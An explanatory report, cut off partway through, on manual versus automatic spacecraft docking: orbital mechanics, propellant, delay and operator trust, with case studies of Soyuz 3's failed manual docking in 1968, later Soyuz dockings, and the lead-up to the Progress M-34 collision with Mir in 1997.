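# Human and automatic control of spacecraft under time pressure, and the problem of trust

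## How spacecraft are steered near other objects, by people and by computers

Spacecraft in orbit often have to meet, as when a crew ship docks with a station, a cargo ship brings supplies, or an uncrewed vehicle inspects a satellite. Engineers call the meeting a rendezvous and the joining of the two craft docking. Manoeuvres within about a kilometre of another craft are proximity operations. A pilot aboard, a remote operator with a camera picture and a radio link, or a computer can steer the last stretch. American crews docked their Gemini and Apollo spacecraft by hand. The Soviet Union turned to automation early, and in October 1967 two uncrewed craft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, docked automatically.

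There is an old dispute over whether people or computers are better at steering spacecraft that either could control. People have at times wasted propellant, braked too late or sent commands that made a collision more likely, as when a remotely piloted cargo ship, Progress M-34, hit the station Mir in 1997. Automatic systems have failed too, and some flights of the American Mercury programme succeeded only because the astronaut could make up for faulty equipment by hand. Brody (1991), in *Manned versus Unmanned Rendezvous and Capture*, adds that often only one of the two is possible. A spacecraft has to be automated if people are far away and the radio link is poor, and it needs a pilot if it lacks the sensors or computers to steer itself.

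### Thrusters and propellant

A spacecraft changes its speed by firing thrusters, small rocket engines that push the craft one way by expelling gas the other way. Some firings move the whole craft (translation), and others turn it about its centre, changing the direction it points (its attitude). When the firing ends, the craft keeps the speed it has gained because nothing in space slows it down. It therefore uses propellant both to start each movement and to stop it.

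A spacecraft cannot refuel during an approach. On Gemini X in 1966, the rendezvous with an Agena target vehicle used more propellant than planned, and the pilot, John Young, reported 36 percent left just before docking. According to NASA, the flight director then told the crew to skip a practice undocking and redocking to save propellant for later parts of the flight.

The price of a change in speed follows from NASA's *ideal rocket equation*:

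Δv = V × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, m₀ the mass before the firing, m₁ the mass after it, and V the effective speed of the exhaust. Engineers usually quote an engine's specific impulse, in seconds, which gives V when multiplied by 9.81 m/s². If a craft of 7,000 kg, about the mass of a Russian Soyuz, has thrusters with a specific impulse of 300 seconds, the exhaust speed is 2,943 m/s. Changing the craft's speed by 1 m/s then uses 7,000 × (1 − e^(−1/2,943)), or 2.4 kg, of propellant. Setting off towards a station at 1 m/s and stopping in front of it uses 4.8 kg.

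For changes this small, the propellant needed is almost exactly proportional to Δv. For large changes, it rises steeply. In one of Embry-Riddle's *Worked Examples*, a rocket that must gain 6,000 m/s has to start out 6.57 times as heavy as it ends. A docking pilot makes small changes, so one mistaken firing matters little, but repeated mistakes add up. If the 7,000 kg craft has 100 kg of propellant for its approach, it can make about forty changes of 1 m/s, and a correction that itself needs correcting uses up two or three of them.

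### Relative motion in orbit

In June 1965 the crew of Gemini IV learned that pointing at a target and thrusting does not necessarily bring it nearer. James McDivitt and Edward White were supposed to fly in formation with the spent second stage of their launch rocket. According to *Pillars of Confidence*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Gemini programme, McDivitt braked, aimed at the stage and thrust towards it, but after two bursts it seemed to move away and downward. He tried several more times. By the next sunrise the stage was three to five kilometres away, and the crew had used nearly half their propellant by the time he gave up.

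The explanation lies in the link between speed and height. A craft that speeds up along its orbit climbs to a higher one, and a higher orbit takes longer to complete, so the craft that accelerated falls behind. The standard equations for motion near a target in a circular orbit, which the mathematicians' shorthand calls the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, put figures on this. If a craft fires once in its direction of travel and gains Δv, then after a time t it has moved

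forward by Δv × (4 sin(nt)/n − 3t), and upward by 2Δv × (1 − cos(nt))/n,

measured from where it would have been without the firing. The quantity n is 2π divided by the time of one orbit. With a 90-minute orbit and a push of 1 m/s, the craft is 60 m further forward after one minute and has risen only 4 m, much as common sense would predict. After ten minutes it is 410 m forward but also 400 m too high, and from about then on it loses ground. After 18 minutes it has no lead left and is 1.2 km up. One full orbit after the push it is 16 km behind.

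To catch a target that is well ahead, a spacecraft must first slow down. This drops it into a lower, faster orbit, where it gains on the target from below before thrusting forwards to climb to the target's height. A pilot can fly straight at what he sees only at short range and over short times. McDivitt had few ways of knowing this. He had no radar, neither NASA simulator could show the manoeuvre, and he had practised it for just half a day on makeshift equipment. André Meyer, an engineer in the Gemini office, said afterwards that the crew, like everyone else at the centre, "just didn't understand or reason out the orbital mechanics involved". McDivitt had also asked the mission director beforehand whether the rendezvous or the planned space walk mattered more, and when propellant ran low he stopped the rendezvous attempt in time for the space walk.

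Later crews used plots of relative motion, drawn as though the target stood still at the centre. NASA's *Gemini Summary Conference* explains rendezvous in this way and warns that the operation is "rather unforgiving of errors" in the final approach. For that phase, Lineberry, Brissenden and Kurbjun set out a two-step method in an early NASA study of piloted rendezvous. The pilot first watches the target and thrusts at right angles to the line of sight until the target stops drifting, which puts the craft on a collision course. He then controls the closing rate, the speed at which the distance shrinks, so that the craft makes contact gently. To do this he needs to know the distance and the closing rate, but he can judge neither well by eye.

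### What a camera picture hides

A pilot who steers by a picture on a screen can also confuse turning with drifting. The target slides to the right on the screen whether the craft turns slightly to the left or drifts to the left without turning. At 50 m from the target, a one-degree turn shifts the picture as much as an 87 cm sideways movement. If the pilot mistakes a slow turn for a drift and fires the sideways thrusters to stop it, the craft begins to drift.

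In 1965, Long, Pennington and Deal tested docking by television with a full-size moving model of a Gemini spacecraft at NASA's Langley Research Center, reported in *Remote Pilot-Controlled Docking with Television*. With the camera in the model's nose and no special marks on the target, docking was very difficult. Close in, the camera showed only the white inside of the docking cone, so the pilots lined up about 4.6 m out and held the alignment by intuition. The researchers then fixed a cone marked with concentric circles to the target. When the craft turned, the whole pattern moved across the screen with its circles still concentric, but when the craft was displaced, the circles bunched together on one side. This let pilots tell the two kinds of misalignment apart and dock with small error.

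In another part of the study, the camera was placed at the pilot's eye position, and two pilots who had earlier docked by direct sight repeated the task by television. All their dockings stayed within the permitted error of one foot, but the errors varied more than before. Long and colleagues attributed this mainly to the flat picture, which gives no depth and does not change when the pilot moves his head. Two pilots in a simulator are weak evidence for a general rule, but a flat picture has these limits for any pilot.

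If a thruster does not push through the craft's centre of mass, a command to move sideways also starts a turn. In the Langley nose-camera tests, two seconds of vertical thrust left a rotation that took one second of attitude firing to stop. On the space shuttle, firing thrusters to turn the craft could also push it sideways, and NASA's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Handbook* (1988) lists this among the things that made the crew's control near a target less accurate.

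Modern manual docking still relies on a mark of this kind. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of spatial ability and experience on performance*, describe the simulator on which Chinese astronauts train to dock a Shenzhou spacecraft. The trainee takes over at 110 m. A grey cross marks the middle of the screen and a white cross stands on the target. When the two match, the docking ports will meet. For about seven minutes, the trainee controls movement along three axes with the left hand and rotation about three axes with the right. In a trial with 15 novices and 12 experienced operators, the experienced group used much less fuel on the same three approaches (the correlation between experience and fuel use was −0.83).

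### Stopping distance

Suppose a craft approaches at speed v and its thrusters can slow it by a metres per second in each second. It stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the distance it covers is

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a.

For a given deceleration, stopping distance grows with the square of the closing speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A thrust of 350 newtons would slow a 7,000 kg craft at 0.05 m/s². Closing at 2 m/s, the craft would need 40 seconds and 40 m to stop. At 4 m/s it would need 160 m.

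A delay before braking increases the stopping distance by the craft's speed times the delay. At 2 m/s, a ten-second delay adds 20 m, so the craft needs 60 m instead of 40 m. If the pilot should have started braking 40 m from the target but starts ten seconds late, 20 m remain, and the craft hits the target at √(2² − 2 × 0.05 × 20), or about 1.4 m/s. That is 70 percent of its original speed, though the pilot lost only a quarter of the braking time. At 4 m/s, the same delay adds 40 m. The pilot can seldom brake harder, because thrusters of this kind have one level of thrust and he is already using all of it.

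A slow approach is the obvious protection, and it saves propellant because the craft has less speed to gain and lose. But it takes longer, and in that time orbital motion bends the path and the craft may lose sunlight or a radio link. A pilot under pressure to finish is tempted to go faster, but because the formula squares the speed, the danger rises faster than the speed does.

### Who or what does the steering

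"Manual" and "automatic" are the ends of a range. Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, describe a sliding scale for remotely operated robots, from a person who commands each actuator to one who gives instructions now and then and watches. For spacecraft the main arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Who or what fires the thrusters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control aboard | A pilot in the vehicle | McDivitt on Gemini IV |
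| Teleoperation | A person elsewhere, through a radio link and usually a camera picture | A cosmonaut on a station flying a Progress cargo ship with the Russian system TORU |
| Supervisory control | A computer, while a person sets goals and watches | A Progress docking with the crew ready to step in |
| Automatic control | A computer following a fixed programme, with no person in the loop | Kosmos 186 and 188 |
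| Autonomous system | A computer that also chooses among actions | A spacecraft that decides for itself whether to abort |

This report follows NASA's usage, quoted in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), in which automation carries out a pre-planned set of instructions, while autonomy is the capacity to reach goals independently of external control. One vehicle can pass through several of these arrangements in an hour. A Progress spacecraft normally docks using Kurs, a radar-based automatic system, but Brody notes that the station's crew follow the approach closely and are ready to take control. If they take control, supervisory control becomes teleoperation, and the moment of change is called a takeover.

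Distance limits when people on Earth can steer a spacecraft by hand. Fong and colleagues give round-trip radio delays of a few hundred milliseconds between the ground and low Earth orbit, and tens of minutes between Earth and Mars, which is too long for someone on Earth to dock two craft at Mars by joystick.

An automatic docking system measures distance, closing rate, direction and relative attitude with radar, lasers or cameras. It compares these measurements with programmed values, calculates a thruster firing, and repeats the cycle many times in the time a person takes to look. It can include the orbital equations in every cycle. But it processes a false measurement in the same way as a true one, and a fixed programme cannot handle a situation that its designers left out. The pilot sees a picture and perhaps a few numbers. He calculates little, and instead compares what he sees with how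 a good approach looked in training. This makes him less precise, but he may recognise that a reading cannot be right, or that the target is not where everyone expected it.

Brody finds it almost irrelevant whether a person or a computer triggers the long-range burns, since computers calculate them in either case. The workload rises sharply in the final approach, and there he favours manual control where possible, arguing that "humans are good controllers but poor monitors". He supports this with accidents in nuclear plants and underground railways. His inference is reasonable, but the accidents show only that a person whom the designers have reduced to watching may be a weak safeguard when the computer fails, not that a pilot docks better than a computer.

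### Human limits under time pressure

A person who expects a signal and has one response ready reacts in roughly a fifth of a second, during which a craft moving at 2 m/s travels 40 cm. Noticing that an approach has gone wrong, working out why and choosing a remedy takes far longer. A pilot who has been watching a system that normally works could plausibly take ten seconds.

It is hard to judge the closing rate by eye. A target of width w at distance D fills an angle of about w/D, and if the craft closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of wv/D². For a target 4 m wide and a closing rate of 1 m/s, the image grows by 0.02 degrees per second at 100 m and by 2.3 degrees per second at 10 m, a hundred times faster. A fast craft has to begin braking at long range, where the target hardly seems to change, and by the time the target visibly grows, the craft may be too close to stop. Distance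 is just as hard to judge without instruments. At one point in the Gemini IV chase, McDivitt thought the rocket stage was 60 m away, while White, in the next seat, put it at 260 to 300 m.

People are also less accurate when they hurry. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts measured how long people take to move a hand to a target, and found that the time grows with log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Halving the permitted error adds a fixed amount of time, and people who don't take that extra time miss more often. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) found a similar pattern with a robot arm. Three people used a remotely controlled arm to stack blocks and fit pegs into holes while a video recorder delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. The delay most affected the final positioning, which required the most precision.

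Delay slows people down and also makes them likely to overcorrect. Suppose a craft drifts left at 0.1 m/s and the picture arrives two seconds late. The pilot fires one pulse to the right, which is exactly enough to stop the drift. The screen still shows the craft drifting, so he fires again. Two seconds later he sees it moving right at 0.1 m/s and has to fire to the left. He has used three pulses when one was enough, and if he again fires before the picture catches up, the swings continue. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* explains in control engineering terms that delay limits how fast anyone can correct errors while relying on the result of the last correction.

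Operators find their own way round it. In experiments on a simple remote arm, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most of them adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without instruction. They made a short movement blind, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next. Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, saw the same habit at every delay he tried, from a quarter of a second to two seconds. His four subjects had to steer a simulated arm so that its probe entered a series of holes. With the better of his two control modes, the average time for the task was close to

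137 + 145 × delay (both in seconds).

A two-second delay thus tripled the time, from 137 to 427 seconds. If each pause lasted as long as the delay, the extra 290 seconds correspond to about 145 pauses. The probe went in as accurately as it did without the delay. Pennington had told his subjects that accuracy mattered more than time, so they were free to take longer.

The pilot of an approaching spacecraft has less freedom than the operator of a robot arm. The arm stands still while its operator waits, but a spacecraft closing at 2 m/s moves another 4 m during a two-second pause. To move and wait, the pilot would have to stop before each look, using 4.8 kg of propellant to stop from that speed and another 4.8 kg to get going again, or approach so slowly that the distance covered while waiting does no harm. He can therefore use this laboratory remedy for delay only if he begins the approach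 slowly enough, and he or a mission planner has to decide on that well before anything looks urgent.

### Trust and reliance

Given these limits and the rigidity of a fixed programme, someone has to decide how much to rely on people and how much on computers. Automation researchers mostly use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust, which Hobbs and colleagues adopt for spacecraft. In this definition, trust is a person's attitude that another agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

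Reliance describes what a person does with an automatic system, whether he leaves it on, overrides it or switches it off. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Hobbs and colleagues cite evidence that operators with a very heavy workload tend to rely on an automatic aid even when they do not trust it. A log showing that a pilot left the automation on is therefore poor evidence of whether he trusted it.

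Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on automation in conditions it was not built for, and too little leads to disuse, where they reject a system that would have worked well. A pilot may be right to trust a docking radar fully on an ordinary approach but not at all after a fault in its antenna, so a pilot whose trust matches the radar's average reliability can still misjudge it on a particular approach. Whether a pilot was wrong to take over depends on what he could know at the time, which can't be determined from the outcome alone.

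Most of this research concerns an operator's trust in a machine, but spacecraft control also involves designers' trust in the pilot. Designers decide, often years before a flight, which controls a pilot will have and when he may use them, and those decisions depend on how they judge his skill and steadiness. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the usual scales for rating space technology assumed a trustworthy human controller. A designer who does not make that assumption can lock the controls, and the pilot then cannot show in flight that the designer was wrong.

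Operators also have to judge one another when their spacecraft come close. Hobbs and colleagues summarise research that divides trust between people into belief in the other person's ability, goodwill and principles. Operators at two companies whose satellites are on course to pass near each other can perhaps take all three for granted and still be in difficulty, because each needs to know whether the other will manoeuvre, when, and in which direction. Neither can override the other's controls, and the satellites may still collide if both dodge the same way.

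## Soyuz 3, 1968: a manual docking that used up the propellant

On 26 October 1968 the Soviet test pilot Georgy Beregovoi tried to dock his Soyuz 3 spacecraft by hand with the uncrewed Soyuz 2. An automatic system brought him to within 200 m, but he then used so much propellant that he had to give up. Uncrewed ships of the same type had already docked twice, as Kosmos 186 and 188 in 1967 and as Kosmos 212 and 213 in April 1968, so the automatic system appears to have done better than the pilot. Boris Chertok, a leading designer of Soviet control systems, was deputy head of the group that controlled the flight. His memoir, *Rockets and People* (2011), contains both the propellant figures that count most heavily against Beregovoi and a defence of him.

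### A compromise over who would steer

No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since April 1967, when Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1. The engineers who built Soyuz wanted to repeat the automatic docking with a cosmonaut aboard. Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of cosmonaut training, wanted the cosmonaut to do as much of the steering as possible. They agreed that Igla, the radar system that Soyuz used before Kurs, would bring the ships close together and the pilot would take over at about 200 m. According to Anatoly Zak's history site RussianSpaceWeb, Chertok had proposed in May that the ships dock automatically first, then separate and dock again by hand. That would have allowed a comparison of the two methods in one flight, but the final plan left out the automatic docking.

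The plan put the docking on Soyuz 3's first orbit, in darkness and beyond the range of Soviet ground stations. RussianSpaceWeb's *Flight scenario for Soyuz-2 and -3* attributes the darkness to the launch time, which planners chose so that the ships would land in daylight during the short days of late October. There was also a military argument for docking straight after launch, since it would show that a Soviet ship could reach and destroy an enemy satellite. When Konstantin Bushuyev, a deputy of the chief designer Vasily Mishin, asked for a docking in sunlight, the Soyuz designer Konstantin Feoktistov answered that lights at night were even more reliable, because by day the Sun might shine into the pilot's periscope.

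Mark Gallay, a well-known test pilot who had helped to train the first cosmonauts, warned Bushuyev and Chertok against the plan. He had landed at unlit airfields and considered this a big risk even for an experienced pilot. A cosmonaut on his first flight would be attempting something comparable through a narrow sight, just after experiencing weightlessness for the first time, and would be replacing an automatic system that worked. Gallay asked them to let the man fly for 24 hours first. Bushuyev replied that the extra day would take more propellant for orbit corrections and that the life-support reserves were small. The engineers' one fallback was that, if the docking failed in the dark, the pilot could hover and try again in daylight about 20 minutes later.

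### The approach

Beregovoi lifted off at 11:34 Moscow time, within 0.3 seconds of schedule, and reached orbit about 11 km from Soyuz 2. Igla closed the gap to 200 m. Beregovoi then switched off Igla on his own ship, while Igla on Soyuz 2 stayed on and kept turning that ship's docking port towards him.

He now had to steer by four lights on Soyuz 2, seen through the periscope. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Unpiloted ship lifts off in advance of the historic Soyuz-3 rendezvous mission*, the lights formed a trapezoid in the viewfinder when the ships were misaligned, and the pilot had to manoeuvre until they formed a single straight line. The two upper lights shone steadily and the two lower ones blinked, so he had to notice which pair was blinking to know which way up he was.

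By 12:15, about 40 minutes after liftoff, the ships were 80 m apart and closing at 0.6 m/s, according to tracking data in RussianSpaceWeb's *Upside down*. This was slow enough that a craft able to decelerate by 0.05 m/s each second could stop in less than 4 m. Beregovoi's trouble was orientation. Just before he left radio range, he reported a distance of 40 m, and the last telemetry already showed his docking thrusters using propellant faster than any norm allowed.

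RussianSpaceWeb's *Post-flight analysis of the Soyuz-3 mission* gives the investigators' account of what happened in the dark. When Beregovoi took over, the two ships differed slightly in roll, the rotation about the long axis. A small turn would have matched them, but he rolled so far that he ended upside down relative to Soyuz 2. He continued the approach and tried to force the lights into a line, but the trapezoid they formed grew instead. This told him little, because any pattern of lights grows as a ship gets nearer. The automatic system on Soyuz 2 sensed the wrong orientation and turned that ship aside to prevent a faulty docking. Beregovoi braked at about 30 m and decided to wait for daylight.

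When Beregovoy came out of the Earth's shadow at 12:25, he saw at once that the ships were about 180 degrees apart in roll. He tried for three minutes to correct this. He also tried to approach again, but the more he moved, the further out of line the ships became. The pressure gauge for the docking thrusters read 110 atmospheres, below the 135 at which he had been told to shut them down. When the control centre in Crimea regained contact at about 13:00, he reported that he felt great but that his mood was lousy.

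Other accounts differ. NASA's *50 Years Ago, Soviets Return Cosmonauts to Space* puts Beregovoi within about one metre of Soyuz 2, while he and Mishin's notes give the closest distance as 30 to 40 m. Asif Siddiqi writes in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history that NASA published, that the ship banked 180 degrees automatically despite Beregovoi's efforts to compensate, which would make the automatic system the cause of much of the trouble. But the investigators found that the automatic rendezvous had worked as planned. Beregovoi also told them he had not understood that he needed to turn over, which he is unlikely to have said if he had been fighting an automatic roll.

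### Forty kilograms in two minutes

An analysis group at the control centre reported that the automatic approach had used 30 kg of propellant, and that after the takeover Beregovoi had used more than 40 kg in two minutes. Chertok reports these amounts without saying how long the automatic phase lasted. The usual figure of 20 minutes comes from RussianSpaceWeb, which attributes the whole comparison to him. The rates are then

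automatic control: 30 kg / 20 minutes = 1.5 kg per minute

manual control: 40 kg / 2 minutes = 20 kg per minute,

so the pilot used propellant about 13 times as fast as the machine.

Mishin noted that day that manual control had used about 52 kg. Kamanin wrote in his diary that the two phases together had used 80 kg, leaving 8 to 10 kg, which the ship would need to hold its attitude during the braking burn for the return to Earth. These figures agree fairly well, since Mishin's 52 kg and the automatic phase's 30 kg add up to 82 kg, and the analysis group had said "more than" 40. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-2 completes its mission* reports telemetry from the next day showing 7.5 kg in Soyuz 3's docking tanks and 85 kg in Soyuz 2's. Soyuz 3 had another 29 kg in separate attitude-control tanks, and Beregovoi landed safely on 30 October.

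The approach itself needed little of this propellant. With hydrogen peroxide thrusters like Beregovoi's, changing the speed of a 6.6-tonne ship by 1 m/s takes roughly 4 kg, so stopping from 0.6 m/s would have taken less than 3 kg. Nearly all the rest must have gone on turning the ship, on making and then fixing faulty corrections, or on an accident that Beregovoi described after landing.

Beregovoi said that while hovering near Soyuz 2, he unbuckled to fetch a camera from a bag and caught the hand controller with a belt or a foot. In Kamanin's version, more than 30 kg of propellant had gone before Beregovoi noticed. In Chertok's version, Beregovoi put the loss at about 30 atmospheres of pressure, from a reading of 160. The gauge fell from 160 to 110 overall, so the accident would account for 30 of the 50 atmospheres lost. If the pressure fell in step with the propellant, that is three-fifths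 of Mishin's 52 kg, or 31 kg, close to Kamanin's figure. Beregovoi would then have used only about 20 kg on purpose. This estimate is rough, and most of the numbers come from Beregovoi. The accident also cannot explain everything, because telemetry showed excessive use while he was still approaching, before he went out of radio range. Even the accidental loss resulted from manual control, which required a live controller with a person moving about beside it.

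The two-minute figure is also doubtful. Beregovoi took over at 200 m, had reached 80 m by 12:15 and was still manoeuvring after 12:25. If those times are right, he flew by hand for more than ten minutes, and the two minutes can only cover the heaviest firing. Spread over ten minutes, Mishin's 52 kg is 5.2 kg per minute, about three and a half times the automatic rate, which is poor but far below 13 times.

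Even with a corrected rate, the comparison is between two different tasks. Igla flew the long approach from 11 km, using radar to measure distance and closing rate. Beregovoi flew the last 200 m, where a pilot has to control position and attitude together and constantly correct small errors. After his mistake in roll, he was also chasing a target that turned away from him. A fair test would compare his propellant consumption with the automatic system's over the last 200 m of the Kosmos flights, but Chertok does not report that figure. The automatic system did complete the whole task within its propellant supply on both Kosmos flights.

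### The dispute over blame

The day after he landed, Beregovoi told the State Commission, which oversaw the flight, that he had needed half a day to get used to weightlessness and had felt nauseous for 10 to 12 hours. He argued that a pilot should have at least 12 hours in orbit before having to manoeuvre. Pavel Belyayev, who had commanded Voskhod 2 in 1965, told Chertok during the flight that a temporary mental fog always follows the sudden change to weightlessness, even in an experienced pilot. Chertok made the same point to his colleagues, saying that they had made Beregovoi search for the lights ten minutes after liftoff, though the tracking data suggest that it was half an hour or more.

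Darkness made the docking harder. A shiny antenna in the periscope's field of view kept Beregovoi's eyes from adapting to the dark. In daylight he recognised the roll error immediately, which is good evidence that he would have had a better chance on the sunlit side of the orbit.

He also complained about the hand controller. The ship responded to the slightest movement, and the lever had no resistance to help him feel what he was doing. "This is good for an automatic system," he said, but it made a person nervous. He asked for some free play at the start of the lever's travel and resistance after that. An oversensitive control makes overcorrection much more likely.

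On the Volga simulator, Beregovoi had learned to correct small errors in roll, but he had never met an upside-down target. After the flight someone told him that he should also have looked for the main Igla antenna on Soyuz 2, whose position would have shown him which way up the target was, but the simulator did not show that antenna. Before the flight, Gallay had doubted that the simulator's builders could reproduce the real dynamics by the deadline. Beregovoi added that he had received the flight programme too late to rehearse it and argue about it.

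In a diary entry quoted in Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, Kamanin reasoned that if such an experienced test pilot could not dock by hand, the manual system was too complex to use in weightlessness. Chertok came close to agreeing, writing that the developers had made a human being "the decisive yet least reliable link in the control loop". At the control centre, he told his colleagues that they themselves were at fault for accepting a night approach with no time to adapt. Zoya Degtyarenko, who represented the specialists in orbital calculations, refused her share of the blame. She said her group could have arranged a daylight docking, but the managers had insisted on daylight landings and other engineers had feared "ionic holes", which disturbed the ship's orientation sensors.

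The engineers who blamed Beregovoi also had evidence. Every system on both ships had worked, and the investigators ruled out the possibility that technicians had mounted the lights on Soyuz 2 in the wrong places. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-3 in orbit*, when controllers asked Beregovoi during the flight how the lights had been arranged, he checked his journal and replied that they were as usual. Even Kamanin, his main supporter, concluded that Beregovoi did not remember whether the blinking lights, the cue he did have, belonged at the top or the bottom. Mishin told Kamanin that his bureau didn't need pilots, because one of its engineers could have done such a simple operation.

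The training scores point the same way. RussianSpaceWeb's *Choosing the Soyuz-3 pilot* gives the results of three rehearsals on the Volga simulator in September 1968 for Beregovoi and his two backups:

| Date | Beregovoi | Boris Volynov | Vladimir Shatalov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Satisfactory | Good | Excellent |
| 24 September | Good | Excellent | Excellent |
| 27 September | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |

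Siddiqi reports that Beregovoi failed an examination before launch, scoring 2 out of 5, and scored 4 on his second attempt. The sources disagree about individual marks, but all of them rank Beregovoi below his backups. Kamanin, his commander in the Second World War, still pushed for him. Beregovoi's low marks support the engineers' case against him but weaken any case against pilots in general, because the failure of the weakest of three candidates is a poor guide to what the other two could have done.

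Almost everyone who judged the flight had a stake in it. Kamanin had chosen the pilot, and Feoktistov had recommended docking in darkness. Yevgeny Bashkin, who led the inquiry, had helped to develop the procedure with the four lights. Armen Mnatsakanyan, the designer of Igla, was also part of the inquiry. The night before Beregovoi's launch, thirteen members of the control group had asked Mnatsakanyan to cancel the docking, apparently because they did not trust Igla, and he had refused on his own authority. He later remarked that Beregovoi had been "fighting with Igla".

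The investigators' finding on the roll error is still convincing, since it rests on telemetry and Beregovoi's own account largely agrees with it. He misread a signal he had learned on the ground. But the planners had given him only that signal, and he had to read it in the dark, alone, out of contact and newly weightless. The State Commission had its secretariat draft a finding that did not directly accuse him. In public the flight was a triumph, and Beregovoi received his second medal as Hero of the Soviet Union and a promotion to major general, but he never flew in space again.

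### Soyuz 4 and 5

For the next docking, Sergei Afanasyev, the minister responsible for the spacecraft industry, pressed Mishin to use the automatic system. Mishin had said he did not need pilots, yet he insisted on a manual docking. Gerovitch explains that the engineers now had to prove that their manual controls worked at all. Shatalov, one of Beregovoi's backups, practised 800 dockings on a ground simulator. On 16 January 1969 he docked Soyuz 4 with Soyuz 5. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-4 and Soyuz-5 dock in orbit*, the crews checked their propellant afterwards and found the supplies in order.

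Igla brought the ships to 100 m apart, where Shatalov took over. According to Orbital Focus, a spaceflight history site, he was closing at 25 cm per second at 25 m. In his own account, which the site reproduces as *Cosmonaut Shatalov Describes the Docking*, he describes stopping about 40 m from Soyuz 5 over Africa, hovering until the ships came within television range of the ground, and making contact at a few centimetres per second.

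Shatalov's success is often linked to his 800 rehearsals, and they probably helped. Practice on that scale can make reading a sight and handling a lever habitual, and Beregovoi had struggled with both. But the planners had changed almost everything else too. Shatalov had been in orbit for two days. He docked in daylight, without the four lights, and in contact with the ground. Volynov was aboard Soyuz 5 and held it in the right attitude. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the pilots were also now instructed to watch the target's main antenna and report "umbrella up" or "umbrella down", which would have exposed Beregovoi's mistake in seconds. Shatalov had also scored better than Beregovoi before either of them flew. His success shows that a pilot could dock a Soyuz by hand without running short of propellant, but with so many other changes, it cannot show how much the training contributed. Instructors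 later required only 150 simulated dockings of other trainees, so they evidently did not think 800 were necessary.

Shatalov's next flight showed the limits of training more clearly. In October 1969 he and Aleksei Yeliseyev were to dock Soyuz 8 with Soyuz 7 by hand after an automatic approach, but Igla failed. Ground controllers used orbit corrections to bring the ships within sight of each other. Shatalov had no instrument to measure distance or closing rate, kept losing sight of the other ship as he manoeuvred, and could not dock. Chertok held that the cosmonauts were not to blame, because the designers had not given them the equipment. Soviet planners later allowed manual docking only when the automatic system had failed, and a pilot could then no longer count on Igla's measurements. After Soyuz 8, engineers therefore began work on a separate instrument to measure distance and closing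 rate.

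## Progress M-34, 1997: a remotely piloted cargo ship hits Mir

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering the cargo ship Progress M-34 towards the station by remote control. The ship came in too fast, flew past the docking port and punctured Spektr, one of the station's laboratory modules. The three men aboard Mir survived, but the station lost nearly half its electrical power. Like Shatalov on Soyuz 8, Tsibliyev had no instrument reading of distance or closing rate, but in his case ground controllers had deliberately switched the radar off.

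### A radar that Russia could no longer afford

The makers of the Kurs docking radar were in Ukraine, which became a foreign country when the Soviet Union broke up. They had raised the price by 400 percent, according to *All Heaven in a Rage* (Burrough, 1998). Each Progress burned up in the atmosphere with its Kurs equipment after its mission, so Russia needed a new set for every flight. Michael Foale, the American aboard Mir at the time, put the cost at $2 million (Spry, 2026, *We talk with astronaut Michael Foale about the 1997 Space Station Mir crisis*). Leaving Kurs out would also make the ship lighter at launch (NASA, *Collision and Recovery*).

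The intended replacement was TORU, the remote control system that Russian engineers had developed in the early 1990s as a manual backup and that cosmonauts were still using in 2026. *Collision in Space*, an analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center of the human factors in the accident, describes how narrow TORU's role had been. The flight rules told the crew to call off the docking if Kurs failed while a Progress was more than 1 km away. In earlier TORU dockings, cosmonauts had taken over within 200 m of Mir, with only the last and slowest part of the approach left to fly. Without Kurs, a cosmonaut would have to fly the ship in from several kilometres away, and in 1997 ground controllers set out to test whether he could.

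### How TORU works

The pilot sits inside Mir and steers the Progress by watching a monitor in the core module, which shows the view of the station from a television camera on the approaching ship. He has two hand controllers, much like those of a Soyuz. The left one moves the ship up, down and sideways, and he uses his little finger to work a small lever beside it that speeds the ship up or brakes it. The right one turns the ship. A radio link carries his commands to the thrusters with almost no delay over a few kilometres.

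The monitor shows a white grid over the picture. The station's image doubles in size each time the distance halves, so the pilot can estimate the distance by counting the squares Mir fills. The flight plan for June 1997 used these sizes to schedule the braking.

The grid does not show speed directly, so the pilot has to estimate the distance twice and divide the difference by the time between the estimates. Suppose he can read the size of the image to within 5 percent. At 1,000 m, his distance estimate may be wrong by up to 50 m. If the ship closes at 5 m/s, it is 850 m away 30 seconds later, and his second estimate may be wrong by up to about 42 m. If the two errors run in opposite directions, he may conclude that the ship has covered as little as 58 m or as much as 242 m, which gives a speed between about 2 and 8 m/s. A longer interval gives a more accurate speed, but the ship comes 5 m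 closer every second he waits.

### The near miss of March 1997

Tsibliyev made the first long-range attempt on 4 March with another cargo ship, Progress M-33. He took control at 8 km, the greatest distance at which the television system worked. The main command link failed and the backup took over, but no picture appeared on his monitor. Aviation Week's *Progress capsule fails to redock with Mir* reported at the time that the crew had given up when the screen went blank. With the ship still approaching, Tsibliyev steered it clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. They later guessed that it had missed Mir by 30 to 200 m. Furniss, writing for Flight International after the June accident, judged that firing the thrusters in March had apparently prevented a much worse collision.

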